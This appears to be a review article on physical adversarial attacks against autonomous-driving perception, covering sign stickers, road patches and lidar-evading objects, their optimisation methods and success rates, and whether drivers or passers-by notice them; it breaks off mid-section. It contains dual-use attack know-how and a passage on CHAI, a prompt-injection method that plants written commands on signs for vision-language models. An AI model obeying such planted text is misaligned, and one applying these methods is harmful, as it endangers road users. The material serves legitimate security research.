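# Physical attacks on autonomous driving perception, and whether people notice them

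## Driving perception, physical attacks and the people who might notice them

A physical attack on driving perception is a deliberate change to a road scene that makes the neural networks in a car miss something, misread it, or report something that is not there. The change may be a sticker on a stop sign, a poster on the back of a van, a pattern painted over a whole car, a patch on the asphalt, or a beam of projected light. Most of these changes are in plain view, unlike the better-known attacks on digital images, in which the altered picture looks the same as the original. A person on or near the road may therefore see the change, distrust it, and have it removed or take the wheel. How much protection that offers depends on what the car does with an image, who is looking, and what they are supposed to be looking for.

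### From sensor to steering

*Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World*, in which Chi, Msahli and colleagues survey about fifty published attacks, describes a typical driving system as a chain that runs from sensors to a perception model, a planner and a controller. Cameras record colour and texture. Lidar sweeps a laser around the car and turns the echoes into a three-dimensional cloud of points, while radar measures distance with radio waves and works better in rain and snow. Tesla's Autopilot relies mainly on cameras, whereas Waymo's cars also carry lidar. The perception model is a neural network that identifies objects, signs or lane lines from camera or lidar data. The planner uses that output and the car's position on a map to choose a path and a speed, and the controller converts the plan into commands for the steering, motor and brakes.

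The planner receives only the perception model's output, so an error early in the chain carries through to later stages unless another sensor or the next few video frames contradict it. An attack's success can therefore be measured at two levels. Model-level success is the share of images or frames in which the perception model errs. System-level success is the share of drives in which the error changes what the car displays or does. A high model-level rate does not guarantee a high system-level rate, and only tests on whole vehicles can show how much the two differ.

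### What the person in the driver's seat has to do

The usual vocabulary for driving automation comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering association SAE International. It defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation on any road a human could manage).

At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed at the same time, but the driver must still watch the road, judge what is on it and correct the system. According to the chart in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), people at this level are still driving, even with their feet off the pedals, and must supervise constantly.

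At Level 3, the system performs the whole driving task within set conditions, such as a traffic jam on a motorway. The driver does not have to monitor the road but must respond when the system issues a "request to intervene". Resuming control is called a takeover. SAE International illustrates the difference between this readiness and monitoring with a fire alarm, which people can notice without having been watching it.

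At Level 4, the system also handles its own failures, stopping the car safely if necessary, and anyone on board is a passenger. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, summarizes this as "system drives, you ride".

The levels describe expected roles, so a driver who stops paying attention at Level 2 still has the driver's role, even though they aren't performing it. SAE International stresses that the levels apply to whichever feature is switched on, so one car can operate at different levels during a single trip. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the levels because it acts only for a moment, though a car at any level may have it.

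A Level 3 system alerts the driver to take over when it detects that it is about to leave its permitted conditions or that something has failed. A perception model that makes an error with high confidence may trigger neither check. In that case the driver gets no alert, and had no duty to be watching the road when the artefact came into view. In principle, then, the driver is a safeguard against physical attacks at Level 2, a doubtful one at Level 3 and none at Level 4.

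### Adversarial examples, on a screen and on a road

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning model make a mistake. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopt this broad definition in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Much of the literature uses a narrower one, in which the input must also be a barely altered copy of a normal image. Yan and Yin (2025) still describe the changes as imperceptible to human eyes in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*.

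The narrow version has a compact mathematical form. Let $x$ be an image, $y$ its correct label, $f$ the model, and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta} \; L(f(x+\delta),\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

The constraint means that no single pixel value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, may move by more than $\epsilon$. The quickest method takes one step:

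$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),\, y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for every pixel, the direction that raises the loss. The attack then changes each pixel's value by $\epsilon$ in that direction. Each change has little effect alone, but the effects of thousands of changes add up.

All of this assumes that the attacker can change pixel values directly in the file, which is impossible from the roadside. A physical attack changes the scene without altering the car's software. The object, print, paint or light pattern that carries the attack is called the artefact. An artefact confined to a small printed area, such as a sticker or poster, is called a patch, and a pattern spread over a car's bodywork is called vehicle camouflage.

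A perturbation tuned to exact pixel values is unlikely to reach the perception model intact. The printer gets colours slightly wrong, daylight changes, and the lens and sensor alter the image further. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Seeing isn't Believing* that a sign's size, shape and reflections in the image also keep changing as a car approaches it, while the artefact itself stays the same.

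The first measurements were more mixed than this reasoning suggests. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed adversarial images, photographed them with a phone and fed the photographs to an image classifier. They reported a "destruction rate", the share of successful adversarial images that stopped working once printed and photographed. With the one-step method, the rate was 12.5% at $\epsilon = 16$ and 61.1% at $\epsilon = 2$. For the method with the subtlest perturbations, it ranged from 72% to 90%. Subtler perturbations were thus less likely to survive printing and photographing. The photographs were taken indoors, from roughly straight ahead.

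In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) printed perturbed stop signs on office paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres to imitate a full-sized sign a few metres away. For one attack on YOLO, a widely used object detector, the destruction rate (the share of adversarial images that no longer fooled the detector once photographed) rose from 32% at the shorter distance to 86% at the longer one. Lu and colleagues concluded that a car would read such a sign correctly in most frames as it approached.

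That conclusion was too reassuring. The detector found only 28% of the unaltered printed signs at the longer distance, so the comparison was based on few signs. One of the attacks, built against a different network, worked better from further away. None of the methods had made any allowance for distance. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), another group's algorithm, Robust Physical Perturbations, then fooled road-sign classifiers in drive-by tests. Zhao and colleagues attacked object detectors and reported success rates of up to 92.4% at distances from 1 to 25 metres and angles of up to 60 degrees to either side.

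Such attacks generally gained robustness by becoming more visible. Gilmer and colleagues describe the best-known adversarial stop signs as "far from subtle". This trade-off is not inevitable, however. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) included a real printer and camera in the optimisation, so that each adjustment was based on the classifier's output for an actual photograph. With a perturbation budget of $\epsilon = 4$, the number of correct classifications on six printed images fell from five to none, whereas ordinary digital perturbations of the same size left three. In a driving simulator, a patch with a budget of 8 cut an object detector's average precision, a standard accuracy score, from 43.29% to 4.22%. Tests on six flat prints in front of a phone and in a simulator are weak evidence about roads, but they show that pixel-level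 changes can survive printing and photography, even though they rarely have.

### What the attack does and what the attacker knows

An object detector produces a set of boxes, each with a confidence that it contains an object and a probability for each type of object. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold. A hiding attack pushes a real object's score below that threshold, so the detector misses the object and the car might drive through a junction without stopping. An appearing attack makes the detector report an object that is not there, such as a stop sign on a blank wall, which might make the car brake unnecessarily.

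In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target model's internals, including its structure and parameters, and can compute the gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge but may still be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs, as Gilmer and colleagues note. Chi and colleagues say that most commercial driving systems are black boxes to outsiders, and they assume that an attacker would work on an open-source model with the same function and hope the attack transfers. An attack transfers when it is built on one model and also works against a different one.

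Attacks do sometimes transfer to models they were not designed against. Kurakin and colleagues showed some of their printed images to a phone app running a model they had not attacked, and the app misclassified them. Zhao and colleagues report outdoor success rates of up to 72%, the best of several results, against research detectors they treated as black boxes. A production car surrounds its detector with other software, so these figures are weak evidence of how the car would behave.

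### Conspicuous, unnatural, perceptible, suspicious

Papers on physical attacks tend to use "perceptible", "conspicuous", "unnatural" and "suspicious" interchangeably, which causes much of the confusion about human observers. A change is perceptible if a person can see it when looking for it, and conspicuous if a person notices it without looking for it. It is unnatural if it looks out of place in the scene, and suspicious if it makes a person think that something is wrong or that somebody means harm. In this literature, "stealth" can mean the absence of any of the four.

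Each pair can come apart, as these invented cases illustrate:

| Pair | A case that separates them |
|---|---|
| Conspicuous, unnatural | A bright mural on a roadside wall catches the eye, and it belongs there. |
| Perceptible, suspicious | A dirty patch on the road is in full view, and drivers think nothing of it. |
| Perceptible, conspicuous | Anyone who looks for a small sticker on a stop sign will find it, but a driver may pass without noticing. |
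| Perceptible, unnatural | A tree's shadow visibly changes a sign and looks like what it is. |
| Conspicuous, suspicious | A bus wrapped in advertising is hard to miss and worries nobody. |
| Unnatural, suspicious | A car covered in cartoon faces looks out of place in traffic, and people put it down to the owner's taste. |

The survey by Chi and colleagues shows how easily being visible is confused with being suspicious. They grade attacks by "visibility", defined as how noticeable the disturbance is, and rate patches and painted vehicles high. But they give a low rating to an attack that consists of driving another car along a chosen path. That car is as visible as any other on the road, but nothing about it arouses suspicion.

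An attacker needs only some of these properties, and sometimes none. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a realistic case in which an attack had to be indistinguishable from the original and could not find a compelling one. Somebody who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down, without knowing anything about machine learning. Subtlety can still help, because a subtle attack is easier to deny and may go unnoticed for longer. Gilmer and colleagues add that whether people can tell two images apart depends on how much time they have and whether they have a reason to look for differences. A driver passing a sign may have neither, unlike someone studying a photograph.

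### Who might notice, and what noticing has to achieve

Of the people who might notice an attack, the driver has the least time. At 60 km/h, a car covers 25 metres, the longest range that Zhao and colleagues tested, in about a second and a half. The driver may well see the artefact earlier, but the car's mistake may not be apparent until the car fails to slow down.

Other road users, such as pedestrians, cyclists, people in other cars and residents who pass the same sign regularly, may have longer to look and may know how the place looked before. They cannot take control of the affected car, and they usually cannot tell that it has misread the sign, because it still looks correct to them.

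Road crews have the authority and tools to clean or replace a sign. They don't need to suspect an attack to do this, because a defaced sign is a maintenance job whatever the motive. But they have no authority to remove a pattern from a privately owned van.

Driverless fleets also have remote staff. SAE International distinguishes remote driving, in which a person elsewhere brakes and steers in real time, from remote assistance, in which a person gives advice when the car meets a situation it cannot manage. In one SAE example, a Level 4 vehicle stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, identifies an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. An appearing attack, which makes the car detect an object that isn't there, could end the same way. A hiding attack, which keeps the car from detecting a real object, is harder to catch because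 the car won't request help with an object it hasn't detected.

Many papers rely on these people without naming them. In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) state the common premise that "human can easily detect and remove unnatural attacks". A few paragraphs later, they write that attacks are given away by being "conspicuous", which is a different claim. The premise drives the research. Of the 48 physical attacks they surveyed, 20 were claimed to be natural or stealthy, and 11 of those claims came from papers with no experiment to support them. Their own study, in which people rated the naturalness of simulated driving images, supplies some of the missing evidence on appearance but did not test whether people would remove an attack.

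"Detect and remove" packs together four steps, and each can fail separately:

1. **Seeing the artefact.** Somebody has to notice it while doing something else, which depends on its conspicuousness and on where that person is looking.
2. **Judging it abnormal.** The observer has to decide that it does not belong or that something is wrong. A mural or a stain can fail to prompt that judgement however clearly people see it.
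3. **Acting in time.** A driver has to connect the oddity with the car's behaviour and complete a takeover before the error does damage. A strange sticker is no reason to grab the wheel for someone who has never heard that stickers can fool cars.
4. **Getting it removed.** Somebody has to report the artefact or deal with it directly, and somebody with the right to do so has to take it away.

If a driver had an 80% chance of passing each of the first three steps, given success at the one before, the chance of passing all three would be about 51%. Removing the artefact takes longer, but any of the observers can start the process, including one who never rides in an automated car. Removal doesn't help vehicles that have already encountered the artefact, so its value depends on how long the artefact stays up and how many susceptible cars pass it in that time.

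## How an object on the road can fool a perception model

How easily people notice an artefact depends on its appearance, which follows largely from how attackers compute it. Almost all published attacks use the same procedure. The attacker chooses a surface to alter, such as the face of a sign. Software puts a starting pattern on the surface, simulates how a camera would see it from various positions and runs the simulated images through the perception model. A loss function then calculates a single number for how far the model's outputs are from the error the attacker wants. The software computes the gradient of that number, as in the digital attacks described earlier, and uses it to adjust every point of the pattern slightly. This cycle repeats hundreds or thousands of times. The attacker then prints the result, puts it in front of a real camera and counts how often the model errs.

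With simulation, the attacker can adjust the pattern without reprinting the sign and driving past it each time. The method's weakness is that patterns which work on simulated images can fail under conditions the simulation left out.

### One pattern for many views

A perturbation computed for a single view works best at one distance and fades at others, as Lu and colleagues found. The standard remedy is expectation over transformations, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. It scores a pattern by its average performance over many views instead of its performance in one:

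$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y^* \mid t(x'))\big] \; - \; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'),\, t(x))\big] .$$

Here $x$ is the original object, $x'$ the altered one and $y^*$ the label the attacker wants. Each transformation $t$ is a simulated change of view, such as a rotation, a change of size, dimmer light or camera noise, and the software draws it from the range $T$. $P$ is the probability that the model assigns to $y^*$. The second term measures how different the two objects look after the same transformation, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for that difference.

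A small invented example shows what the averaging does. Suppose that two patterns give a model the following probabilities of reading a stop sign as a speed limit:

| Distance | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 10% | 65% |
| 15 m | 95% | 70% |
| 25 m | 10% | 60% |
| Average probability | 38% | 65% |
| Average loss ($-\log P$, lower is better for the attacker) | 1.55 | 0.43 |

An attacker who simulated only the 15-metre view would choose A. Over all three distances B scores much better, although it never matches A's best result. The logarithm widens the gap because it heavily penalises near-certain failure. B is also more useful against a moving car, because it gives the wrong label more than half the probability at every distance, while A causes one wrong reading between two correct ones.

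A computer cannot average over every possible view, so the software draws a new random sample of views at each step. Athalye and colleagues used this method to colour a 3D-printed turtle so that an image classifier would label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from different viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82, something else wrong in 16 and a turtle in two. A 3D-printed baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was labelled that way in 59 of 100 photographs. The method does not guarantee that an object will fool the classifier from views outside the simulated range.

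### Robust Physical Perturbations

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) developed a related method for road signs at about the same time, in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. Their algorithm, Robust Physical Perturbations or RP2, looks for the pattern $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta} \; \lambda\, \|M_x \cdot \delta\|_p \; + \; \text{NPS} \; + \; \mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim X^V}\, J\big(f_\theta(x_i + T_i(M_x \cdot \delta)),\, y^*\big).$$

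The mask $M_x$ is a grid of ones and zeros. Multiplying the pattern by it removes everything outside the chosen areas, so the attack changes only the sign and not the trees or sky behind it, which no attacker could control. To choose these areas, Eykholt and colleagues first let the pattern cover the whole sign, with a penalty that favours a few concentrated changes, to find where the classifier was most sensitive. They then drew the mask around those places.

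The term $\lambda\|M_x \cdot \delta\|_p$ is the size penalty. It makes large changes costly, and a higher $\lambda$ gives a fainter pattern.

The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies the distances to all the printable colours, then adds up these products across the pattern. A colour that matches any printable one contributes nothing, because one of its distances is zero. If a printer could produce only black (0), mid-grey (0.5) and white (1), mid-grey would score 0 and a darker grey of 0.25 would score $0.25 \times 0.25 \times 0.75 \approx 0.05$.

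The last term is the expected loss over viewing conditions. $J$ measures how far the classifier $f_\theta$ is from giving the target label $y^*$, so the attacker minimises it. The images $x_i$ come from a collection $X^V$ that includes synthetic variations and real photographs of the sign at different distances, angles and light levels. Athalye and colleagues had used only synthetic views, which can miss subtle physical effects. The function $T_i$ keeps the pattern aligned with the sign, so if the sign appears rotated in a photograph, the pattern rotates too.

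Eykholt and colleagues tested the results on two classifiers they had built, one for US signs and one based mainly on German signs. The stationary tests used 15 combinations of angle and distance, with distances from about 1.5 to 12 metres. For the moving tests, they filmed the signs from a car approaching at up to 20 mph, then classified every tenth frame.

| Artefact | Classifier | Stationary | Moving car |
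|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering a stop sign | US | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers imitating graffiti on a stop sign | US | 66.7% | – |
| Black and white stickers on a stop sign | US | 100% | 84.8% |
| Similar stickers on a stop sign | German-based | 80% | 87.5% |
| Poster altering the arrow of a right-turn sign | US | 73.3% | – |

The percentages count only the times the classifier read a sign as the label the attackers had chosen, such as a speed limit of 45. The results were striking in 2017, but the tests were small. Each percentage for the stationary tests comes from 15 viewpoints, and the driving tests took place on a straight track. Some attacks also succeeded only narrowly. When the camera was close to the sign with black and white stickers and 45 degrees to the side, the classifier gave "speed limit 45" a probability of 37% and "stop" 31%.

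The researchers had also cropped the sign out of each picture by hand before classifying it. When they used looser, partly random crops instead, the stickers produced the chosen label 70% of the time on the US classifier and 60% on the other. The classifiers were still wrong 90% and 100% of the time, respectively, so the stickers still caused errors with imprecise crops but gave the attackers less control over which wrong label appeared.

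### Why the patterns are visible

A camera has to resolve a pattern before the pattern can affect a model. A US stop sign is about 76 centimetres across, and RP2's classifiers worked on images of 32 by 32 pixels. Even when the sign filled the image, each pixel covered about 2.4 centimetres of it, and finer detail was blurred out. Only coarse patterns of blotches or blocks remain, and people can see those too.

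A change confined to a small area has to be stronger still. A digital attack can add up tiny effects from every pixel in the image. If all the pixels on a sign mattered equally and the model responded in proportion, stickers covering a tenth of it would need changes ten times as large for the same effect. A shift of 8 brightness levels out of 255, which is hard to see, would become a shift of 80, which is obvious. RP2 searches for sensitive areas, which reduces the extra strength needed but does not eliminate it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that RP2's signs are only slightly altered if one counts the changed pixels and ignores how much each has changed.

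Athalye and colleagues found that fooling a model from a wider range of views also requires a larger change. The average change per pixel, in the colour units they used, was $5.6 \times 10^{-5}$ for flat images that had to fool the model despite modest rotations and changes of size. It was about a hundred times larger, $5.9 \times 10^{-3}$, for simulated solid objects that had to fool the model from any side.

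Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) show the same trade-off on a single sign in *ShapeShifter*. They attacked Faster R-CNN, a research detector that first proposes regions likely to contain an object and then classifies each one. A strong version of their pattern made it label a stop sign as a person in 13 of 15 indoor photographs, while a fainter version did so in two. Both versions left the white letters untouched so that people could still read the word "stop", but Chen and colleagues accept that a person would probably notice the strong pattern.

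Xu and colleagues avoided this trade-off in their small tests, but most attackers have accepted that the attack will be visible and tried to make it look ordinary. RP2's masks, for instance, imitate graffiti.

### From classifiers to detectors

RP2's results were for classifiers, which name the sign in a picture that contains little else. A car's camera films a whole street, so a detector must find the sign before it can name it. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) objected on these grounds in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran RP2's photographs and videos through two unmodified detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Both found the altered stop signs about as well as real ones.

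Lu and colleagues blamed the cropping, because cutting a sign out neatly and resizing it makes a distant or slanted sign look much like one seen from nearby and straight ahead. RP2's patterns had therefore never been tested against the full effect of a change in viewpoint. A detector draws its boxes less precisely, and the pattern lands in a different part of the box from one frame to the next. The detector YOLO also bases each prediction on at least 64 by 64 pixels, four times as many as RP2's classifiers received, and can use the sign's surroundings. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) similarly argues that cropping by hand poorly imitates the way a detector selects its boxes.

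Lu and colleagues made a narrower objection than the title suggests. They argued that nobody had yet built a physical pattern that fooled a detector, and that there were good reasons to think doing so might be impossible, but they did not claim that detectors were immune.

RP2's developers responded within two months with *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017), which reported that either a printed sign or a pair of stickers could fool YOLO. Chen and colleagues criticized the note because it did not disclose the algorithm and its only evidence was an indoor video filmed at short range. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues gave a full response in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018).

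Their early attempts bore out part of the objection: a pattern stopped working when the sign moved to another position in the image. They therefore added random positions and rotations to the simulated views and replaced the loss. The version of YOLO they attacked, YOLO v2, divides an image into 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each, 1,805 in all. The new loss for hiding a sign is

$$J_d = \max_{s,\,b} \; P(s, b, \text{stop sign}),$$

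the highest probability of a stop sign in any box $b$ of any cell $s$. Once the attack has pushed the highest value below the detection threshold, all the others are below it too, and the detector reports no sign. The size penalty changed as well. It now punished differences between neighbouring pixels, which made the patterns smoother and extended their range.

In videos that began about nine metres from the sign, YOLO v2 missed a stop sign covered by the poster in 85.6% of indoor frames and 72.5% of outdoor frames. With two stickers on a real sign, the rates were 85.0% and 63.5%. These figures count every frame without a detection, including any in which YOLO would have missed a clean sign. Gilmer and colleagues note that detectors also miss some unaltered signs.

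Chen and colleagues had a better control, a real stop sign placed beside the altered one in a car park. They drove towards both at 5 to 15 mph. Faster R-CNN found the real sign in every frame. It recognised the sign with the "person" pattern as a stop sign in one of 405 frames, and never recognised the signs with two other patterns in 445 and 367 frames. In most of these frames it detected nothing where the altered sign stood. The attack failed in the indoor test at 60 degrees, where the detector recognised the stop sign through all three patterns. Chen and colleagues had not simulated the distortion caused by steep viewing angles.

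Zhao and colleagues then extended the range of attacks on detectors, which by their account had previously worked up to about 12 metres and 15 degrees. Their hiding attack targets the network's internal layers as well as its final output, favouring patterns that make the internal features for an altered sign differ from those for a clean one. It also places the sign in front of realistic backgrounds during the simulation, because detectors learn what usually surrounds an object. For appearing attacks, they nested two patterns, one for long range and one for short range. Outdoors, success rates exceeded 60% against YOLO v3 and 78% against Faster R-CNN.

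Earlier appearing attacks were less reliable. Eykholt and colleagues put several copies of one sticker on a wall and a cupboard, and YOLO v2 detected non-existent stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. A detector can also make this kind of error without an attacker, for example when a pedestrian wears a shirt with a road sign on it.

So Lu and colleagues were right about RP2's original signs and about what a pattern would have to withstand, but some patterns do fool detectors. The tests used detectors from the 2010s, mostly at low speed and without the rest of a driving system. They show that the attack is possible but provide little evidence of how often a current car would miss such a sign.

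### Vehicles, road surfaces and solid objects

Vehicle camouflage, like an attack on a flat sign, changes only colours, but the pattern has to work on a curved body that other cars' cameras view from every side. The turtle method suits this case because the software wraps a pattern around a three-dimensional model of the object, renders it in random poses and traces each pixel of the rendered image back to the part of the pattern it came from. Athalye and colleagues tried the method in simulation on ten shapes, including cars and taxis. Across 200 combinations of shape and target label, the classifier gave the attacker's label in 83.4% of views on average, though some patterns did far worse. The result shows that the calculation works on curved surfaces. Because the tests again used classifiers, it doesn't show that a pattern would make a detector miss a car in traffic.

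A patch on the road can attack a different function. Automated lane centring, a Level 2 feature, finds the lane lines, plots a path midway between them and steers along it. There is no object to hide and no label to change, so the attacker has to alter the shape of a line. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) did this with the Dirty Road Patch attack in *Dirty Road Can Attack*. Its objective adds up the slope of the planned path at every point $d$ in every frame $t$:

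$$\sum_{t} \sum_{d} \rho_t'(d) .$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the system's planned path in frame $t$, and $\rho_t'(d)$ is its slope. Raising or lowering the sum bends the path to one side, and the steering follows. Another term suppresses bright marks. The pattern contains only shades of grey no brighter than the real lane lines, which stay visible.

A single misread camera frame has almost no effect on the car's path. Sato and colleagues attacked OpenPilot, open-source driver-assistance software that limits how fast the steering can turn. At 45 mph, even an extreme steering error moves the car at most 0.3 millimetres sideways before the next frame arrives. The attack must therefore work in many successive frames, and each error changes what the camera sees next because it moves the car. Sato and colleagues used a simple model of the car's motion to calculate where each wrong steering command would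 take it, and adjusted the following frames to match. Ordinary expectation over transformations does not account for this dependence between frames, because it treats views as independent random samples.

In simulations based on recorded drives, the attack's shortest patches made the car leave its lane in 66% of cases, while patches optimised for a single frame by expectation over transformations never did. With the longest patches, the rates were 100% and 50%. Plain white lines drawn over the same areas made the car leave its lane in 2.5% of cases at the shortest length and 54% at the longest.

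A printed patch also worked in front of a real camera. On a 1:12 model road, OpenPilot planned to steer 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the 23.4 degrees that Sato and colleagues had calculated. Without the patch, it planned to steer 0.9 degrees to the right. The camera was stationary in that test, and they did not try a full-sized patch on a road.

*On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) rates simple drawn lines as less effective than the Dirty Road Patch but a more serious weakness, because the patch takes much more effort and requires white-box access. It cites as examples small stickers and lane lines projected from a drone at night, both of which misled a Tesla Model S.

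None of these colour changes does much to lidar, which measures shape. Cars that combine a camera with lidar might therefore seem safe, since the lidar would still register an object that the camera missed. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) challenged that assumption in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*. Their attack, MSF-ADV, changes the shape of a solid object such as a traffic cone, which affects both the camera image and the lidar's cloud of points. It solves

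$$\min_{S^a} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\mathcal{L}_a(t(S^a)) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_r(S^a, S)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta(S^a, S) \le \epsilon .$$

Here $S$ is the normal object and $S^a$ is the reshaped one. $\mathcal{L}_a$ is the system's confidence in detecting the object, and $\mathcal{L}_r$ penalises rough surfaces and shapes that would extend below the road. The constraint limits how far any point on the surface may move. In the systems tested, fixed rules combine the results of a camera network and a lidar network. The attack lowers the confidence of both networks, so the rules have no detection from either one to combine.

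The lidar software sorts the points into a grid and records, for example, how many fall into each cell. Because a point is either in a cell or outside it, a tiny change to the object's shape usually leaves the counts unchanged, so the attacker has no useful gradient to follow. Cao and colleagues replaced this in-or-out rule with a steep but smooth curve during the optimisation.

They inserted the objects digitally into 100 recorded road scenes, in which the systems had detected the normal versions every time. Both networks missed the reshaped cone in all 100 scenes and a reshaped toy car in at least 91. Random dents of similar average size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes, so damage alone does not explain the result. Again, smaller changes worked less well. The cone escaped detection in every scene when each point could move up to two centimetres along any axis, in 93% when the limit was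 one centimetre, and in 76% when it was half a centimetre. Across a range of distances, averaging over simulated positions raised the success rate from about 80% to 96%.

The physical evidence is more limited. In a lidar-only test, a full-sized printed cube went undetected in 107 of 108 frames recorded from a real vehicle, while a normal box of the same size was detected in 84 of 99. To test lidar and camera together, Cao and colleagues used a small printed cone on a miniature road, where the attack succeeded at 18 of 20 positions.

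### Transfer between models

All these attacks start from a model that the attacker can examine. Their threat to other cars depends on transfer, and the results vary widely:

| Attack | Success on the model it was built for | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, poster, outdoors | 72.5% (YOLO v2) | 40.2% (Faster R-CNN) |
| Eykholt and colleagues, stickers, outdoors | 63.5% (YOLO v2) | 18.9% (Faster R-CNN) |
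| Chen and colleagues, "person" pattern, indoors | 12 of 15 images | 0 to 14 of 15 images, across seven detectors |
| Chen and colleagues, pattern without a target label, indoors | 10 of 15 images | 0 of 15 for six detectors, 3 of 15 for one |
| Zhao and colleagues, best results | 92.4% | 90% indoors, 72% outdoors |
| Sato and colleagues, road patch | at least 90% | 63% on average |
| Cao and colleagues, toy car | 91% to 97% | about 75% on average |

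The rows are not directly comparable, because the researchers defined success differently. In this table, an attack by Chen and colleagues counts as a success if the detector reported no stop sign with a confidence of 30% or more. Eykholt and colleagues used a version of Faster R-CNN with a default threshold of 80%, so a sign detected with 60% confidence would have counted as missed. Their transfer rates therefore look higher than they would with a 30% threshold.

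The models in the last two rows were also closely related. Sato and colleagues moved their patches between three versions of OpenPilot's lane detector, although the versions differed considerably in design. Cao and colleagues built four systems from two lidar networks and two camera networks, so most pairs of systems shared a network. In their miniature test of transfer, they used the same camera network that the attack had been built to fool.

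Chen and colleagues tried one set of patterns on seven other detectors, so their results are probably the best guide to how an attack would work on an unfamiliar one. The "person" pattern hid the sign from one detector in 14 of 15 images and from another in none. An attacker without access to a car's software could not predict which result to expect.

### Signs with written instructions

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text and can answer in words. Because such a model can read the words on a sign, an attacker may be able to write text that the model treats as an instruction, instead of computing a pattern to fool it. This is a form of prompt injection, in which a model follows text as a command when it should treat it as information from its surroundings.

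Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) developed such an attack in *CHAI*, short for "command hijacking against embodied AI". Their method searches for effective wording instead of adjusting pixels. It builds a dictionary of promising phrases, which then guides a second model in producing the signs. They tested it on models for emergency drone landing, driving and aerial object tracking, and on a real robotic vehicle.

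This attack exploits a different weakness from the one RP2 exploited. A conventional sign detector can only choose from a fixed list of objects, so it cannot follow a written order. A vision-language model may recognise the sign perfectly and still go wrong by following the words. Passers-by also see legible words, which they may find odd, instead of meaningless blotches.

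## From a misread image to a wrong manoeuvre

Most of the success rates given so far are percentages of frames or photographs, but a car does not brake or steer because of a single frame. Perception models make mistakes even without an attacker, so carmakers add functions that compensate for errors. Some of these functions also weaken attacks, while others make a brief error last longer.

### How a car can absorb an error

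The perception model's output usually goes first to a tracker, which links detections of the same object across frames. The tracker starts a record of an object only after several consecutive detections and deletes it only after several consecutive misses. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives some typical settings. Baidu's driving system Apollo needs four detections to start a record and six misses to delete it, while one research tracker waits for 40 misses. At 20 frames per second, Apollo would keep a sign on record for 0.3 seconds after last detecting it, and the research tracker would keep it for two seconds. A hiding attack that succeeds only in scattered frames therefore has no effect, and neither does an appearing attack that succeeds in only one or two.

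Braking distance determines which errors matter. A car travelling at speed $v$ and slowing at a rate $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop. At 30 mph, with hard braking at 6 m/s², that is about 15 metres. If the car first detects a stop sign closer than this, it can no longer stop at the line, however clear the image. From far away, the sign is too small to detect with or without an attack. A hiding attack therefore has to keep the sign undetected from the point where it would become detectable to the point where the car can no longer stop in time, and hiding it elsewhere makes little difference.

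Other sources of information can contradict the camera. Lidar can confirm that a van is there, but it is little help in reading a speed limit, and Cao and colleagues showed that reshaping an object can hide it from both sensors. An up-to-date stored map can supply a permanent sign that the camera missed or cast doubt on one that should not exist. Many cars also have separate safety functions, such as automatic emergency braking, which help most when they do not rely on the perception model that the attack has fooled.

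### Stop signs in a simulator

Wang and colleagues were among the first to measure how much these layers matter. They printed full-sized stop signs with three published hiding attacks: the attack by Zhao and colleagues, a 2022 attack by Jia and colleagues, and RP2. They filmed the signs at the roadside from 45 metres down to 4 metres and measured how often four detectors found them at each distance. They then fed a simulated car detections at the same rates, so if a detector had missed the sign in 60% of frames at some distance, the simulator randomly dropped the sign from 60% of frames there. The simulated car had a tracker, Apollo's planner and standard controllers.

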